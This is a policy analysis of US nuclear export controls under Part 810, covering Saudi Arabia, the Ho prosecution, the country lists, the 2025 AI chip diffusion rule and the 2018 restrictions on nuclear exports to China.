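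The type of authorization an employer needs to share reactor technology with a foreign employee in the United States can depend on whether the employee has the NRC's unescorted access, which involves a background check. For example, two Chinese citizens on work visas may need the same reactor manuals. One works at an operating power plant and has unescorted access. A general authorization covers this engineer if the employer has a confidentiality agreement and tells the Energy Department about the access. The other works in a design office and has never had unescorted access anywhere, so the employer has to apply for a specific authorization. The application covers the engineer's education, work history and every country where the engineer has lived for more than six months. It also includes a signed promise not to use the technology for explosives or any military purpose, even after leaving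 the job.

The background check gives some reason to treat the two differently, though it was designed to keep saboteurs out of power plants, not to protect designs. The signed promise is the weakest part of the arrangement. It may deter someone who hopes to stay in the United States, but the department can do very little about an engineer who has gone home.

Part 810 covers an American engineer who advises a reactor operator abroad, even if the engineer has no employer and sends no equipment or documents. A retired engineer who helps a French utility with its reactors can rely on the general authorization and report the work to the department. Similar advice on building a reactor in Saudi Arabia would need a specific authorization. Advice on the safety of an existing, safeguarded reactor can qualify for a faster general authorization almost anywhere, if the engineer notifies the department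 and it approves. Helping a uranium mine needs no permission. The exemption for public information offers some protection to an adviser who only repeats what is in textbooks, but clients usually want more than that from a consultant.

### Saudi Arabia, before and after the agreement

Between late 2017 and February 2019, Energy Secretary Rick Perry granted seven specific authorizations for companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, although the United States had no cooperation agreement with the country. Talks on an agreement had stalled because the Saudis would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The authorizations allowed companies to do preliminary work, such as preparing bids, but not to ship reactor equipment. They were lawful because a cooperation agreement is only one of the considerations in Section 810.9.

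The public first learned of the authorizations from press reports in March 2019. The department normally lets anyone read an authorization about a month after granting it, with the trade secrets removed. This time the companies asked it to withhold the authorizations entirely, and it did. In June, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia disclosed that two of them were dated October 18, 2018 and February 18, 2019. Both came after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a Virginia resident, on October 2, 2018.

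Critics in Congress thought the administration was giving away leverage while the Saudis still refused its terms. The US probably lost little leverage, because Saudi Arabia could get ordinary power reactor technology from several other countries. The authorizations don't appear to have won American companies much either. *U.S.–Saudi Joint Declaration Opens New Opportunities for U.S. Nuclear Energy Exports* (Giamo, 2025) lists the four bidders for the first Saudi power station, all state-owned companies from China, Russia, France and South Korea. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a company's good reasons for hiding its designs or prices hardly apply to the fact that the government has approved the transfer.

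The United States and Saudi Arabia finally signed a cooperation agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on August 24 (Arms Control Association, *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). In October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block it (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The vote was still pending in early December, and Zengerle thought the resolution unlikely to win a majority in both houses. Even if the agreement comes into force, the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, could make it difficult to carry out, according to AGSI.

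White House officials insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The text of the cooperation agreement contains no such condition. The IAEA's board must also approve a special safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work starts. This safeguards agreement gives inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, but only to sites where the two countries cooperate. An Additional Protocol would let them look for undeclared work elsewhere.

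Enrichment is the most contentious part. The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense, and it could eventually permit enrichment up to 20 percent. One option is a plant that Americans would build and run. The Arms Control Association, in a November 2026 issue brief, urges senators to reject the agreement. It objects that Saudi Arabia would still gain information from such a plant, and that the United States has never shared enrichment technology with a country that lacks nuclear weapons.

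Even if the agreement enters into force, the Secretary would have to specifically authorize each transfer of that technology under Part 810, and Saudi Arabia's lack of an Additional Protocol would count against approval. But Section 57b also lets the two governments authorize the work in the agreement itself or in a subsequent arrangement, in which case the Secretary would not need to make a Part 810 determination. Two side letters to the agreement remain classified, so it's difficult to know which route the administration plans to use.

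### United States v. Ho

Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalized American citizen born in Taiwan, owned a small consulting company in Delaware and advised China General Nuclear, a large state-owned power company. Prosecutors said that from 1997 until his arrest in 2016, he recruited and paid American experts to help the company in China. They worked on a small modular reactor, on fuel assemblies, on detectors that measure conditions inside the core, and on checking reactor computer codes. Neither Ho nor the experts had authorization from the Energy Department.

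A federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted Ho, his company and China General Nuclear. One of the experts, a former manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had already pleaded guilty. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. In August the court sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $20,000. The case was apparently the first prosecution of its kind under Section 57b.

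The case concerned civil reactors. Prosecutors had to show only that Ho had organized assistance covered by the rule and knew that he lacked permission, not that any of the help had reached a weapons program or that a particular document was secret. Some of the work might have won approval, since the department had allowed Westinghouse to transfer the design of its AP1000 reactor to China during the same years. Because Ho did not apply, the government had no chance to consider approval or to ask China for assurances.

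If the prosecutors' dates are right, Ho recruited experts for almost two decades before anyone stopped him, which suggests that controls on know-how are hard to enforce. A retired engineer can carry knowledge to China on a laptop or in memory, and that is harder to detect than the shipment of a reactor vessel.

The Act allows much heavier penalties than Ho's sentence. A willful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender intended to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The government originally charged Ho under the heavier provision. The Act's fines are only $10,000 and $20,000, though general federal sentencing law allows larger ones. Courts can also order a company to stop a transfer.

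Until 2018 the department could not impose civil fines for violations of Part 810. It could refer a willful offender to prosecutors, but had little recourse against a company that was merely careless. Congress then authorized civil fines, which now exceed $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The fines give companies a stronger reason to keep track of who can open which files. They probably matter less to a lone consultant, whom the department will seldom find unless a client, a colleague or the FBI comes across the work.

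## Country lists in nuclear rules and in the 2025 AI diffusion rule

Part 810's main general authorization depends on a list of countries. For each one, the Secretary of Energy has found in advance that ordinary reactor technology can go there without harming American interests. The Department of Energy said in 2015 that these findings are made on an "advance programmatic basis". Officials don't analyze each transfer or ask the recipient's government for assurances about it.

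This saves time, but the department judges the country instead of the buyer. A careless utility in a listed country avoids the wait that a careful utility in an unlisted country faces. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a country list for AI chips in the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three groups. The rule remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

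### Turning the Part 810 list around

The 1986 version of Part 810 listed the countries that needed a specific authorization, and companies could treat all others as generally authorized. The 2015 version lists the countries that don't need one. The change mainly affects countries that nobody has considered, which now need a specific authorization until an official adds them to the list. The department explained that new countries had appeared since it first wrote the rule, and that some countries had little ability to stop proliferation on their own territory.

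An association of university export control officers counted 77 countries that the proposal would reclassify. The department named only five that had moved up to general authorization in the final rule (Croatia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam), so most of the others presumably moved down. Companies with existing contracts in the countries that moved down could continue if they applied for a specific authorization by August 24, 2015.

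The department mentioned several grounds for putting a country on the list, known as Appendix A: a cooperation agreement, full-scope safeguards, a satisfactory record in nuclear trade, and membership of nonproliferation treaties and regimes. It offered these as examples, not requirements. It also called the classification a matter "committed to agency discretion", a phrase lawyers use for decisions that courts generally won't review.

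The cooperation agreements with Thailand and Norway had both expired by 2015. The department used its discretion to drop Thailand from the list but keep Norway, because talks on renewing the Norwegian agreement were under way. It also left China, Russia and India off the list, though all three had agreements.

Ukraine joined the list a year after Russia seized Crimea. The department wanted to help Ukraine run its 15 reactors, which supplied about half of the country's electricity, without Russian fuel and services. But it worried about transfers to areas the Ukrainian government did not control, so it brought back some case-by-case judgment for Ukraine. Companies had to notify the department at least ten days before starting work there, and the Secretary could still stop a transfer.

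A group of utilities asked the department to add seven more countries to the list, including New Zealand, Jamaica and Namibia, citing their nonproliferation commitments. The department replied that treaties were important but not sufficient, and that the list was for "known nuclear trading partners" that posed little or no risk. New Zealand has no power reactors to buy technology for, so its absence is probably weak evidence of how far the United States trusts it.

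Foreign governments may see the change differently. EnergySolutions, an American nuclear services company, objected that it would tell countries with long records of safe operation that "the United States now views them as a potential liability". The department didn't really answer this, saying only that the list was an administrative tool to avoid unnecessary reviews.

### The NRC's lists

The NRC also uses lists, some to identify permitted destinations and others to limit exports. Its list of 35 destinations that can receive reactor components under a general license is like the new Part 810 list. Its lists of embargoed destinations, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and restricted destinations, which include Israel and Pakistan, work like the old Part 810 list. Small amounts of nuclear material can go almost anywhere under a general license unless the country is on one of these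 two lists. Embargoed countries are ineligible for nearly all general licenses, and restricted countries for only some.

Using both kinds of list is sensible. If the NRC mistakenly leaves a country off its restricted list, someone there might receive a gram of plutonium for a laboratory. The same mistake would matter more with reactor parts, so an exporter needs permission to send those to any country the NRC has not already approved.

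The NRC and Energy Department lists don't match, though. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC last amended its components list in 2014. Neither Croatia nor the United Arab Emirates is on it, although both joined the Energy Department's Part 810 list in 2015. The Emirates has four large power reactors. An American company must apply to send a steam generator there, but not to send unpublished maintenance data on one.

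When the utilities pointed out in their comments that New Zealand and the Philippines were on the NRC's list, the Energy Department dismissed the comparison, saying the NRC's license covered only parts for reactors below 5 megawatts. The department seems to have been wrong, because under the NRC's rule that limit applies to research reactors and not to power reactors. It could have argued instead, more convincingly, that a country might be a safe destination for one part but not for a whole design.

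### How Thailand moved up

Thailand was off the Part 810 list for eleven years. After the country's new cooperation agreement came into force in July 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a determination on April 13, 2026, adding Thailand to the list. The official notice appeared on June 16, though some accounts say May. The Department of Energy links to a Federal Register notice of June 16, and PRIA's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand* (2026), an automated summary of the notice, gives the same day as the date it took effect.

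The list now has 51 destinations. According to PRIA, a small company often needed up to 40 hours of legal help with its first Part 810 filing.

The department dropped Thailand because its agreement had lapsed, and added it back after the two governments concluded another. The technology didn't change in those eleven years, and the department didn't accuse Thailand of anything when it removed the country. The new agreement didn't restore Thailand automatically. The Secretary took about nine months to make the determination, and publication took two more. Even after the new agreement, the NRC's components list still left Thailand out in July 2026.

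### Three groups of countries for AI chips

The diffusion rule set a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced AI chips and relaxed it by country. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rule's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The favored group had eighteen allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries (Britain, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Companies there could buy chips without a license if they promised not to pass them on to anyone outside the group without BIS's permission. A new control on model weights used the same list.

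Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), were in the middle group.

The groups depended on ownership as well as location. A Chinese company's data center in Germany counted as Chinese, and a Polish company's data center in Germany could not use the exemption for allies. This closed a loophole, because a company can rent a building in a favored country much more easily than it can move its headquarters there.

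For the middle group, BIS presumed approval until a country reached its cap and then applied a policy of denial. It set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which for a single chip is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for advanced AI when BIS wrote the rule. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Because the cap was on total performance, a country buying newer chips would have reached it with fewer of them. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit would have been roughly 22,000 chips.

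### Ways to get more

The cap was softer than it looked, because several kinds of purchase fell outside it or raised it.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company and country by the end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

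Small orders needed no license. BIS counted only licensed chips toward the cap, so as the text reads, small orders did not count toward it. The limit on license-free orders applied to everything a buyer and its parent company received in a year, from any number of sellers. This is more thorough than the NRC's rule against exporting a reactor in pieces, which doesn't address parts from several suppliers at once.

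A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. The diffusion rule offered two versions for data centers. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in most of the world after a single approval. BIS was to decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and the company had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

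Other companies could apply for national status unless they came from an embargoed country. They needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build, and BIS could ask the host government for assurances first. Both kinds of status required a company to meet security standards for its data centers. A rejected applicant could still apply for ordinary licenses.

BIS could also raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if its government gave the United States suitable assurances. The rule included a list for countries that had done this, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

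### How the two systems compare

| | Part 810 list | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test for entry | Cooperation agreement, safeguards, trading record and treaty memberships, weighed together | None in the regulatory text, which only names the 18 allies |
| What it limits | The kind of technology | The amount of computing power |
| Way up | Usually a cooperation agreement, then a determination by the Secretary | Government assurances, for up to twice the cap, but no procedure for joining the 18 |
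| Who decides | Secretary of Energy, if State concurs | BIS, which was to review the caps each year with State, Energy and Defense |

It makes sense that the nuclear rules limit kinds of exports and the AI rule limited amounts. A second copy of a reactor drawing adds nothing to the first, so a quota on drawings would be pointless. But a country with 50,000 chips can train models that a country with 500 can't. The nearest nuclear equivalent to the AI cap is the yearly ceiling for each country in the NRC's general license for small amounts of nuclear material. An exporter who reaches that ceiling can apply for a specific license, whereas BIS would normally have refused an application above the AI cap.

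Under a national quota, buyers in the same country would also have competed for the same 790 million TPP. A university could have lost its chips because a cloud company applied first, even if the university was the safer customer. BIS planned to announce on its website when a country had reached its cap, but that warning would not have helped the university. The nuclear lists don't create this problem, because a company receiving nuclear technology under Part 810 doesn't use up anyone else's permission.

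The larger difference is in whether a country could learn how to qualify for better treatment. In 2015, Thailand could find out what it lacked, because the department said that its agreement had expired. Poland, a member of NATO and the European Union, could not learn from the text of the diffusion rule what separated it from Spain or what it could do about it. The rule put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the favored group, while the nuclear cooperation agreement with Euratom covers all 27.

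### Were the caps an insult?

Many governments and companies objected to how the AI diffusion rule grouped countries. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that all EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would start to doubt their supply and look to China instead. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

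The rule's defenders replied that the caps were generous. Fifty thousand H100s cost about $1.5 billion at the time, few data centers had that many, and most countries in the middle group were far from buying that number. A country that wanted more could offer assurances or host a validated company.

The cap's defenders were right that it would not have mattered to most of the 120 countries in the short run, but it would have mattered to the few with large plans. In February 2025 the European Union announced AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and one in Poland would have needed twice as many chips as the country's cap allowed. The caps were also set only through 2027. Because a data center takes years to plan and pay for, a government could not know what it would be allowed in 2028.

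But the size of the cap doesn't really answer the complaint about status. EnergySolutions had made almost the same complaint about the Part 810 list, but in that case the department could point to agreements and safeguards that a country could obtain. BIS could have defended its ranking much more easily if it had published a test for joining the favored group, even a demanding one.

### A rule that stayed on the books

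BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. In the website version of the announcement, Commerce wrote that it had "announced" the rescission, but in the PDF version it wrote that it had "initiated" it.

The PDF was more accurate. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to look at the announcement, and Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), came out on May 12. GAO found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it. It also found that the policy of not enforcing the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review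 Act. That law gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning new regulations.

The diffusion rule's uncertain status raised doubts about an older requirement. Since November 2023, the requirement had covered advanced chips going to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, wherever the chips were shipped. The diffusion rule had moved it to a different section of the Commerce export rules. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received questions about whether the requirement still applied now that nobody was enforcing the diffusion rule. In guidance issued at the end of May 2026, a year after the announcement that had caused the doubt, BIS reasonably answered that it did, because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

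GAO's finding is now out of date because BIS published a new rule on November 19, 2026 that formally rescinds the AI diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The caps and the list of 18 allies are gone. The new rule is already in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

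The new rule also returns to the older kind of list, in which BIS names the places where exports need a license instead of requiring one for the whole world and exempting friendly countries. The list consists mainly of countries where exports already needed a license before the diffusion rule. BIS has added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need a license for these five countries if the exporter reports the transactions.

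In June the Energy Department decided that Thailand could receive reactor technology without individual review, but in November BIS decided that it couldn't receive advanced AI chips without such review. The two decisions are compatible because safeguards and a cooperation agreement are good evidence about what a government will do with reactor technology, but weak evidence about whether a trading company in Bangkok will resell servers to China.

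It is less clear who decides which countries go on the new chip list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) allows the Secretary of Commerce to add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Commerce could therefore restrict a country without asking the State Department, which has a veto over additions to the Part 810 list. Commerce may not even have been in charge of the rule itself, since the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

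## The 2018 restrictions on nuclear exports to China

The United States and China renewed their nuclear cooperation agreement in 2015. In 2018, the Trump administration stopped most new transfers of nuclear technology to China without changing the agreement.

The executive branch could impose the 2018 restrictions because each export still needs its own permission, and China isn't on the Part 810 list of generally authorized destinations. It could refuse technology transfers itself and block equipment and fuel exports at the NRC, without China's consent or a vote in Congress.

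Officials can also leave applications undecided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018), nearly 30 technology requests for China were on hold when the new policy came out. In July 2018, the law firm Morgan Lewis had already concluded that the government had been applying a stricter policy "behind the scenes for some time", so the announcement at least told companies what the policy was.

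### What the framework allows

The policy took effect on October 11, 2018, after a review that the National Security Council began the year before. It sorts exports partly by type of reactor. The AP1000 is a large Westinghouse power reactor, which China builds under a 2007 technology transfer agreement. The CAP1000 is the Chinese version, and the CAP1400 is a larger Chinese design based on it. Hualong One is a separate Chinese design that competes with American reactors abroad. Small modular reactors are smaller units that companies hope to build largely in factories. Non-light-water reactors use a coolant other than ordinary water, such as liquid sodium.

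The Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* gives these starting points:

| Type | Export | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Extending existing authorizations for technology transferred before January 1, 2018, except for small or non-light-water reactors | Presumption of approval |
| Technology | New transfers for operational safety, or to support the sale of a commercially available item | Presumption of approval |
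| Technology | Light-water small modular reactors and non-light-water advanced reactors | Presumption of denial |
| Technology | Other new transfers after January 1, 2018 | Presumption of denial |
| Technology | Source code, and certain engineering and manufacturing techniques | No approval |
| Equipment | AP1000 and CAP1000 projects, and identical major components for the CAP1400 | Presumption of approval |
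| Equipment | Small pressurized-water or non-light-water reactors, if the buyer learns only how to install and operate them | Presumption of approval |
| Equipment | Hualong One, and American components unique to the CAP1400 | Presumption of denial |
| Material | Nuclear material | Presumption of approval |
| All three | Anything for China General Nuclear (CGN) or related companies | Presumption of denial |
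| All three | Exports to other buyers | Case-by-case review, from the starting points above |

In the case-by-case review, officials weigh the risks of military diversion and harm to the American economy against the benefits of the sale, and they can attach conditions. The department told the Congressional Research Service that it could override a presumption of denial only if the United States could enforce measures that sufficiently reduced the risk. It could also refuse an export that had a presumption of approval.

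Under the framework, an American company could probably sell China a finished small reactor, but not the knowledge needed to design one. Separate controls on equipment and technology make this possible, since a single license for "small reactors" would have had to allow or forbid both.

The cut-off date was nine months before the announcement, so a company planning a new transfer for the spring of 2018 could not have known that the restrictions would cover it. The exceptions for safety and sales support soften this effect, but not for software. *US government clamps down on nuclear exports to China*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists codes and software under the presumption of denial, but the framework is stricter and rules out source code outright.

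In principle, the presumption of denial for CGN ends once the US government is satisfied with how the company has dealt with its indictment in the Ho case. Until then, exporters have to work out which companies are related to CGN. Hogan Lovells reports that the department won't publish a list, though exporters can ask about a particular company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* gives the Lufeng power plant as an example. Equipment for the CAP1000 reactors CGN planned there would normally start with a presumption of approval, but CGN's ownership changes that to a presumption of denial.

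### The reasons, and the evidence for them

The administration's main stated reason was the risk of military diversion. Officials said China might use small reactor designs to improve reactors for submarines, floating power plants and disputed islands in the South China Sea. A 2015 government assessment had warned that the AP1000's sealed coolant pumps could help China's naval reactor program. Intelligence agencies then devoted more resources to reviewing transfers to China, and the Energy Department said their findings had raised the risk "beyond what was evident in 2015".

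Most of that evidence is secret. The public part describes what China could do and its policy of combining civilian and military industry, but it doesn't identify any American item that ended up in a submarine. Officials declined to comment when reporters asked whether China was already using the technology this way, according to Reuters' *U.S. tightens controls on China imports of nuclear components*. The title of the Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China’s Illegal Diversion of U.S. Civil Nuclear* (2018), refers to "illegal diversion", a stronger claim than officials supported with public evidence.

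There was better public evidence that China had obtained technology illegally. Allen Ho had pleaded guilty to organizing unauthorized help for CGN. The announcement said CGN was under indictment "for conspiring to steal U.S. nuclear technology", but the charge was taking part in nuclear work abroad without authorization. According to the indictment, the aim was to let CGN design and make reactor components faster and more cheaply. The case supports the complaint about illicit acquisition but provides little evidence about weapons or submarines.

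The third reason was commercial. An official quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US curbs China nuclear exports as Trump warns Americans not stupid* (2018) said the United States could permanently lose foreign markets because of China's effort to "emulate and displace" American products. China had the world's third-largest reactor fleet by 2019, and Pomper (2019), in *China Has Big Plans for Its Nuclear Energy Industry*, observed that the Western industry increasingly saw China as a competitor rather than a rescuer. In his speech *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019), Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, openly presented civil nuclear cooperation as a case study in competing with Beijing.

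This economic reason fits the law on know-how better than the law on equipment. The Secretary of Energy weighs economic interests under Part 810, but the NRC's test is narrower. The NRC would have to read it broadly to find a pump for Hualong One "inimical to the common defense and security" because the reactor might outsell an American one.

### AP1000 pumps and TerraPower

The framework had little effect on existing AP1000 work. NRC licenses stayed in force, and officials expected the "vast majority" of existing technology authorizations to continue. China's first four AP1000s, at Sanmen and Haiyang, were finished or nearly finished by then.

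American companies also kept applying to supply pumps. In October 2019 Curtiss-Wright asked to send six more to China, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Curtiss-Wright Electro-Mechanical Corporation*. The NRC issued a license for pump parts for Sanmen, Haiyang and a test facility in Shenyang without waiting for the 30-day public notice period to end, according to Habighorst's 2022 memo, *Issuance of License Without Waiting for Expiration of 30 Days Public Notice*. The NRC's *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application* (2025) shows that the company applied in February 2025 to export another six pumps for Sanmen's fourth reactor.

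The restrictions treated the AP1000's pumps favorably, which is odd because they were the one component that the 2015 assessment had singled out. The best defense is probably that China already had plenty of pumps to study. Its first four AP1000s alone had 16, four per reactor, so refusing a few more would have hurt Curtiss-Wright without keeping much from the Chinese navy.

TerraPower, the reactor company that Bill Gates co-founded, did much worse. In November 2017 it set up a 50–50 joint venture with a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation to develop a traveling-wave reactor, which turns depleted uranium into usable fuel as it runs. This is a non-light-water reactor, so the technology fell under a presumption of denial, and the exception for older authorizations didn't apply.

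Gates wrote at the end of 2018 that "recent policy changes here in the US" had made the Chinese pilot plant unlikely (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the 'ideal way' for dealing with climate change, says Bill Gates*). TerraPower confirmed in January 2019 that it would not go ahead (Caixin Global, *Nuclear Power Trial in China Will 'Not Proceed'*, 2019). In August 2020, the Chinese partner announced that it would dissolve its two project companies (Tang, *China Atomic Giant Kills Units Set Up to Partner Bill Gates' Terra*, 2020). TerraPower has since turned to a different sodium-cooled reactor, which it is building in Wyoming with Energy Department money. The United States may therefore have gained a demonstration plant, though several years later than the one planned in China.

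### Tighter controls from 2019 to 2026

Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later added their own restrictions. In August 2019 BIS put four CGN companies on its Entity List, which meant exporters needed a license to send them any item covered by the Commerce export rules. BIS said the companies had engaged in or enabled efforts to acquire American nuclear technology for military use. In 2021 the NRC suspended its general licenses for exporting radioactive material and deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in heavy water, to CGN. Its *Order Suspending General License Authority To Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2021) described the suspension as an extension of the 2018 policy.

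In August 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further, at the executive branch's request, and suspended the general licenses for exports to all of China of special nuclear material, natural uranium and thorium, and deuterium for nuclear use. Under its *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Special Nuclear Material* (2023), exporters can still apply for specific licenses. The order mainly affects small shipments, such as laboratory samples. Its stated purpose was better oversight, and it left the presumption of approval for material in place.

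The same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for less sensitive nuclear goods going to China, such as generators for nuclear plants. *Expansion of Nuclear Nonproliferation Controls on the People's Republic of China* (BIS, 2023) estimates 588 extra hours of paperwork at 29.4 minutes per application, which implies about 1,200 more applications a year. The rule was therefore a considerable nuisance even when BIS approved the sale.

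The 2025 restrictions looked more like part of a trade dispute. Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025), a Reuters report from June, cites four people who said Commerce had suspended licenses for power plant equipment. Two of them said the suspensions affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Commerce had confirmed only that it was reviewing strategically significant exports and had suspended some licenses. Reuters couldn't establish a link to the trade war, but the suspensions came within days of restrictions on jet engines, chip design software and ethane, which has no obvious connection to nuclear weapons.

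In July Washington lifted the curbs on chip design software and ethane. It wasn't clear whether Washington had also lifted those on nuclear equipment, according to NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane*. The status of those licenses has remained publicly unclear since. The 2018 framework appears to remain in force in 2026. The NRC still had it on its website after a review in October 2025, and the 2023 suspension of general licenses has no end date.

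### Did the restrictions slow China down?

China's construction of power reactors sped up after 2018. It had about 46 reactors operating at the end of that year and 57 at the end of 2024, while the number under construction rose from about 11 to nearly 30. From 2022 to 2025 the government approved ten or eleven new reactors a year, nearly all of them Hualong Ones or CAP1000s. *U.S. Bets Billions of Dollars in Low-Cost Loans Can Revive Nuclear Power* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Westinghouse, covers $17.5 billion in federal loans to help American utilities order AP1000s and describes China as building its own version of that reactor "at industrial scale".

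These numbers don't prove that denial had no effect, because China had approved hardly any reactors in the three years before 2019 and was likely to catch up anyway. But the projects the framework targeted also went ahead. The first Hualong One started up in 2020 and the first CAP1400 in 2024. CGN began building a CAP1000 at Lufeng in 2025. China started building its own small modular reactor in 2021, and it was already working on a sodium-cooled reactor for which Russia supplied fuel. American refusals may have delayed some of this work, especially the CAP1400, whose designers had to do without certain American parts, but the program as a whole shows no clear delay.

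This is largely because China had acquired the AP1000 design more than a decade earlier, and the framework could not undo that transfer. The pumps were a better source of leverage, since a Chinese plant was still trying to buy them in 2025, but the framework did not block those sales.

The restrictions cost American suppliers money, but the amount is easy to exaggerate. The United States exported $170 million worth of nuclear goods to China in 2017, making China its second-largest nuclear customer after Britain, according to The Jakarta Post. Daily Energy Insider's *DOE outlines Chinese commercial nuclear trade restrictions* reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, called the framework's impact "clearly significant" because it shut some technologies out of the world's largest market. Bowen's *Enabling Nuclear Innovation* (2017) cited projections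 that China would build more than half of the world's new nuclear capacity over the next three decades.

Much of that market would have gone to Chinese companies anyway. China's policy was to replace imports, and its last big order for foreign reactors went to Russia in June 2018, four months before the framework. The hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in 2025 also suggest that trade in parts had continued, though Commerce licenses typically run for four years, so the figure isn't comparable with one year's exports. A Chinese analyst quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) said that American controls on chips "have real teeth" but nuclear ones do not. The analyst is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has reasons to play down the controls, but China's record of reactor construction mostly supports the claim.

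Denying civil nuclear exports seems to have lost American companies some sales and stopped TerraPower's pilot plant, without noticeably slowing China's nuclear power program. The military effect is harder to judge, because the number of power stations China has built is not evidence of its progress on submarine reactors. China's plans for floating nuclear plants, one of the uses officials had warned about, had produced no publicly known plant by 2025, but there is no public evidence that American export policy was the cause. Bowen had recommended a classified study of what China could develop itself or buy from Russia, France and Japan. Such a study would show which American refusals kept something useful from the Chinese navy and which only led China to buy from another supplier.

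## How long authorizations take, and attempts to speed them up

After the 2018 framework on China was released, the Energy Department approved three of the China applications it had been holding. The department says those three raised its average processing time for fiscal 2019 from six months to nine. It approved only 24 applications that year, so a few slow ones could change the average a lot. Based on the rounded figures, the three must have averaged roughly two to three years.

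Most companies that use a general authorization don't wait, so the delays affect specific authorizations, which are few but valuable. GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014) reports the department's estimates that generally authorized transactions were worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year and specifically authorized ones at least $13.6 billion in total since 2009, a similar amount per year. About half of the trade by value therefore had to wait for the Secretary's approval.

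### When the clock starts

Bowen measures authorization time from the day the department receives an application to the day the Secretary approves it. The department starts counting later, once the applicant has provided all the necessary information.

| Period | Average time to approval | Clock starts when the department has |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 130 days | an application |
| Early 2010s | nearly 400 days | an application |
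| Fiscal 2017 | more than 13 months | all the information |
| Fiscal 2018 | 8 months | all the information |
| Fiscal 2019 | 9 months | all the information |
| Fiscal 2020 | 9 months | all the information |

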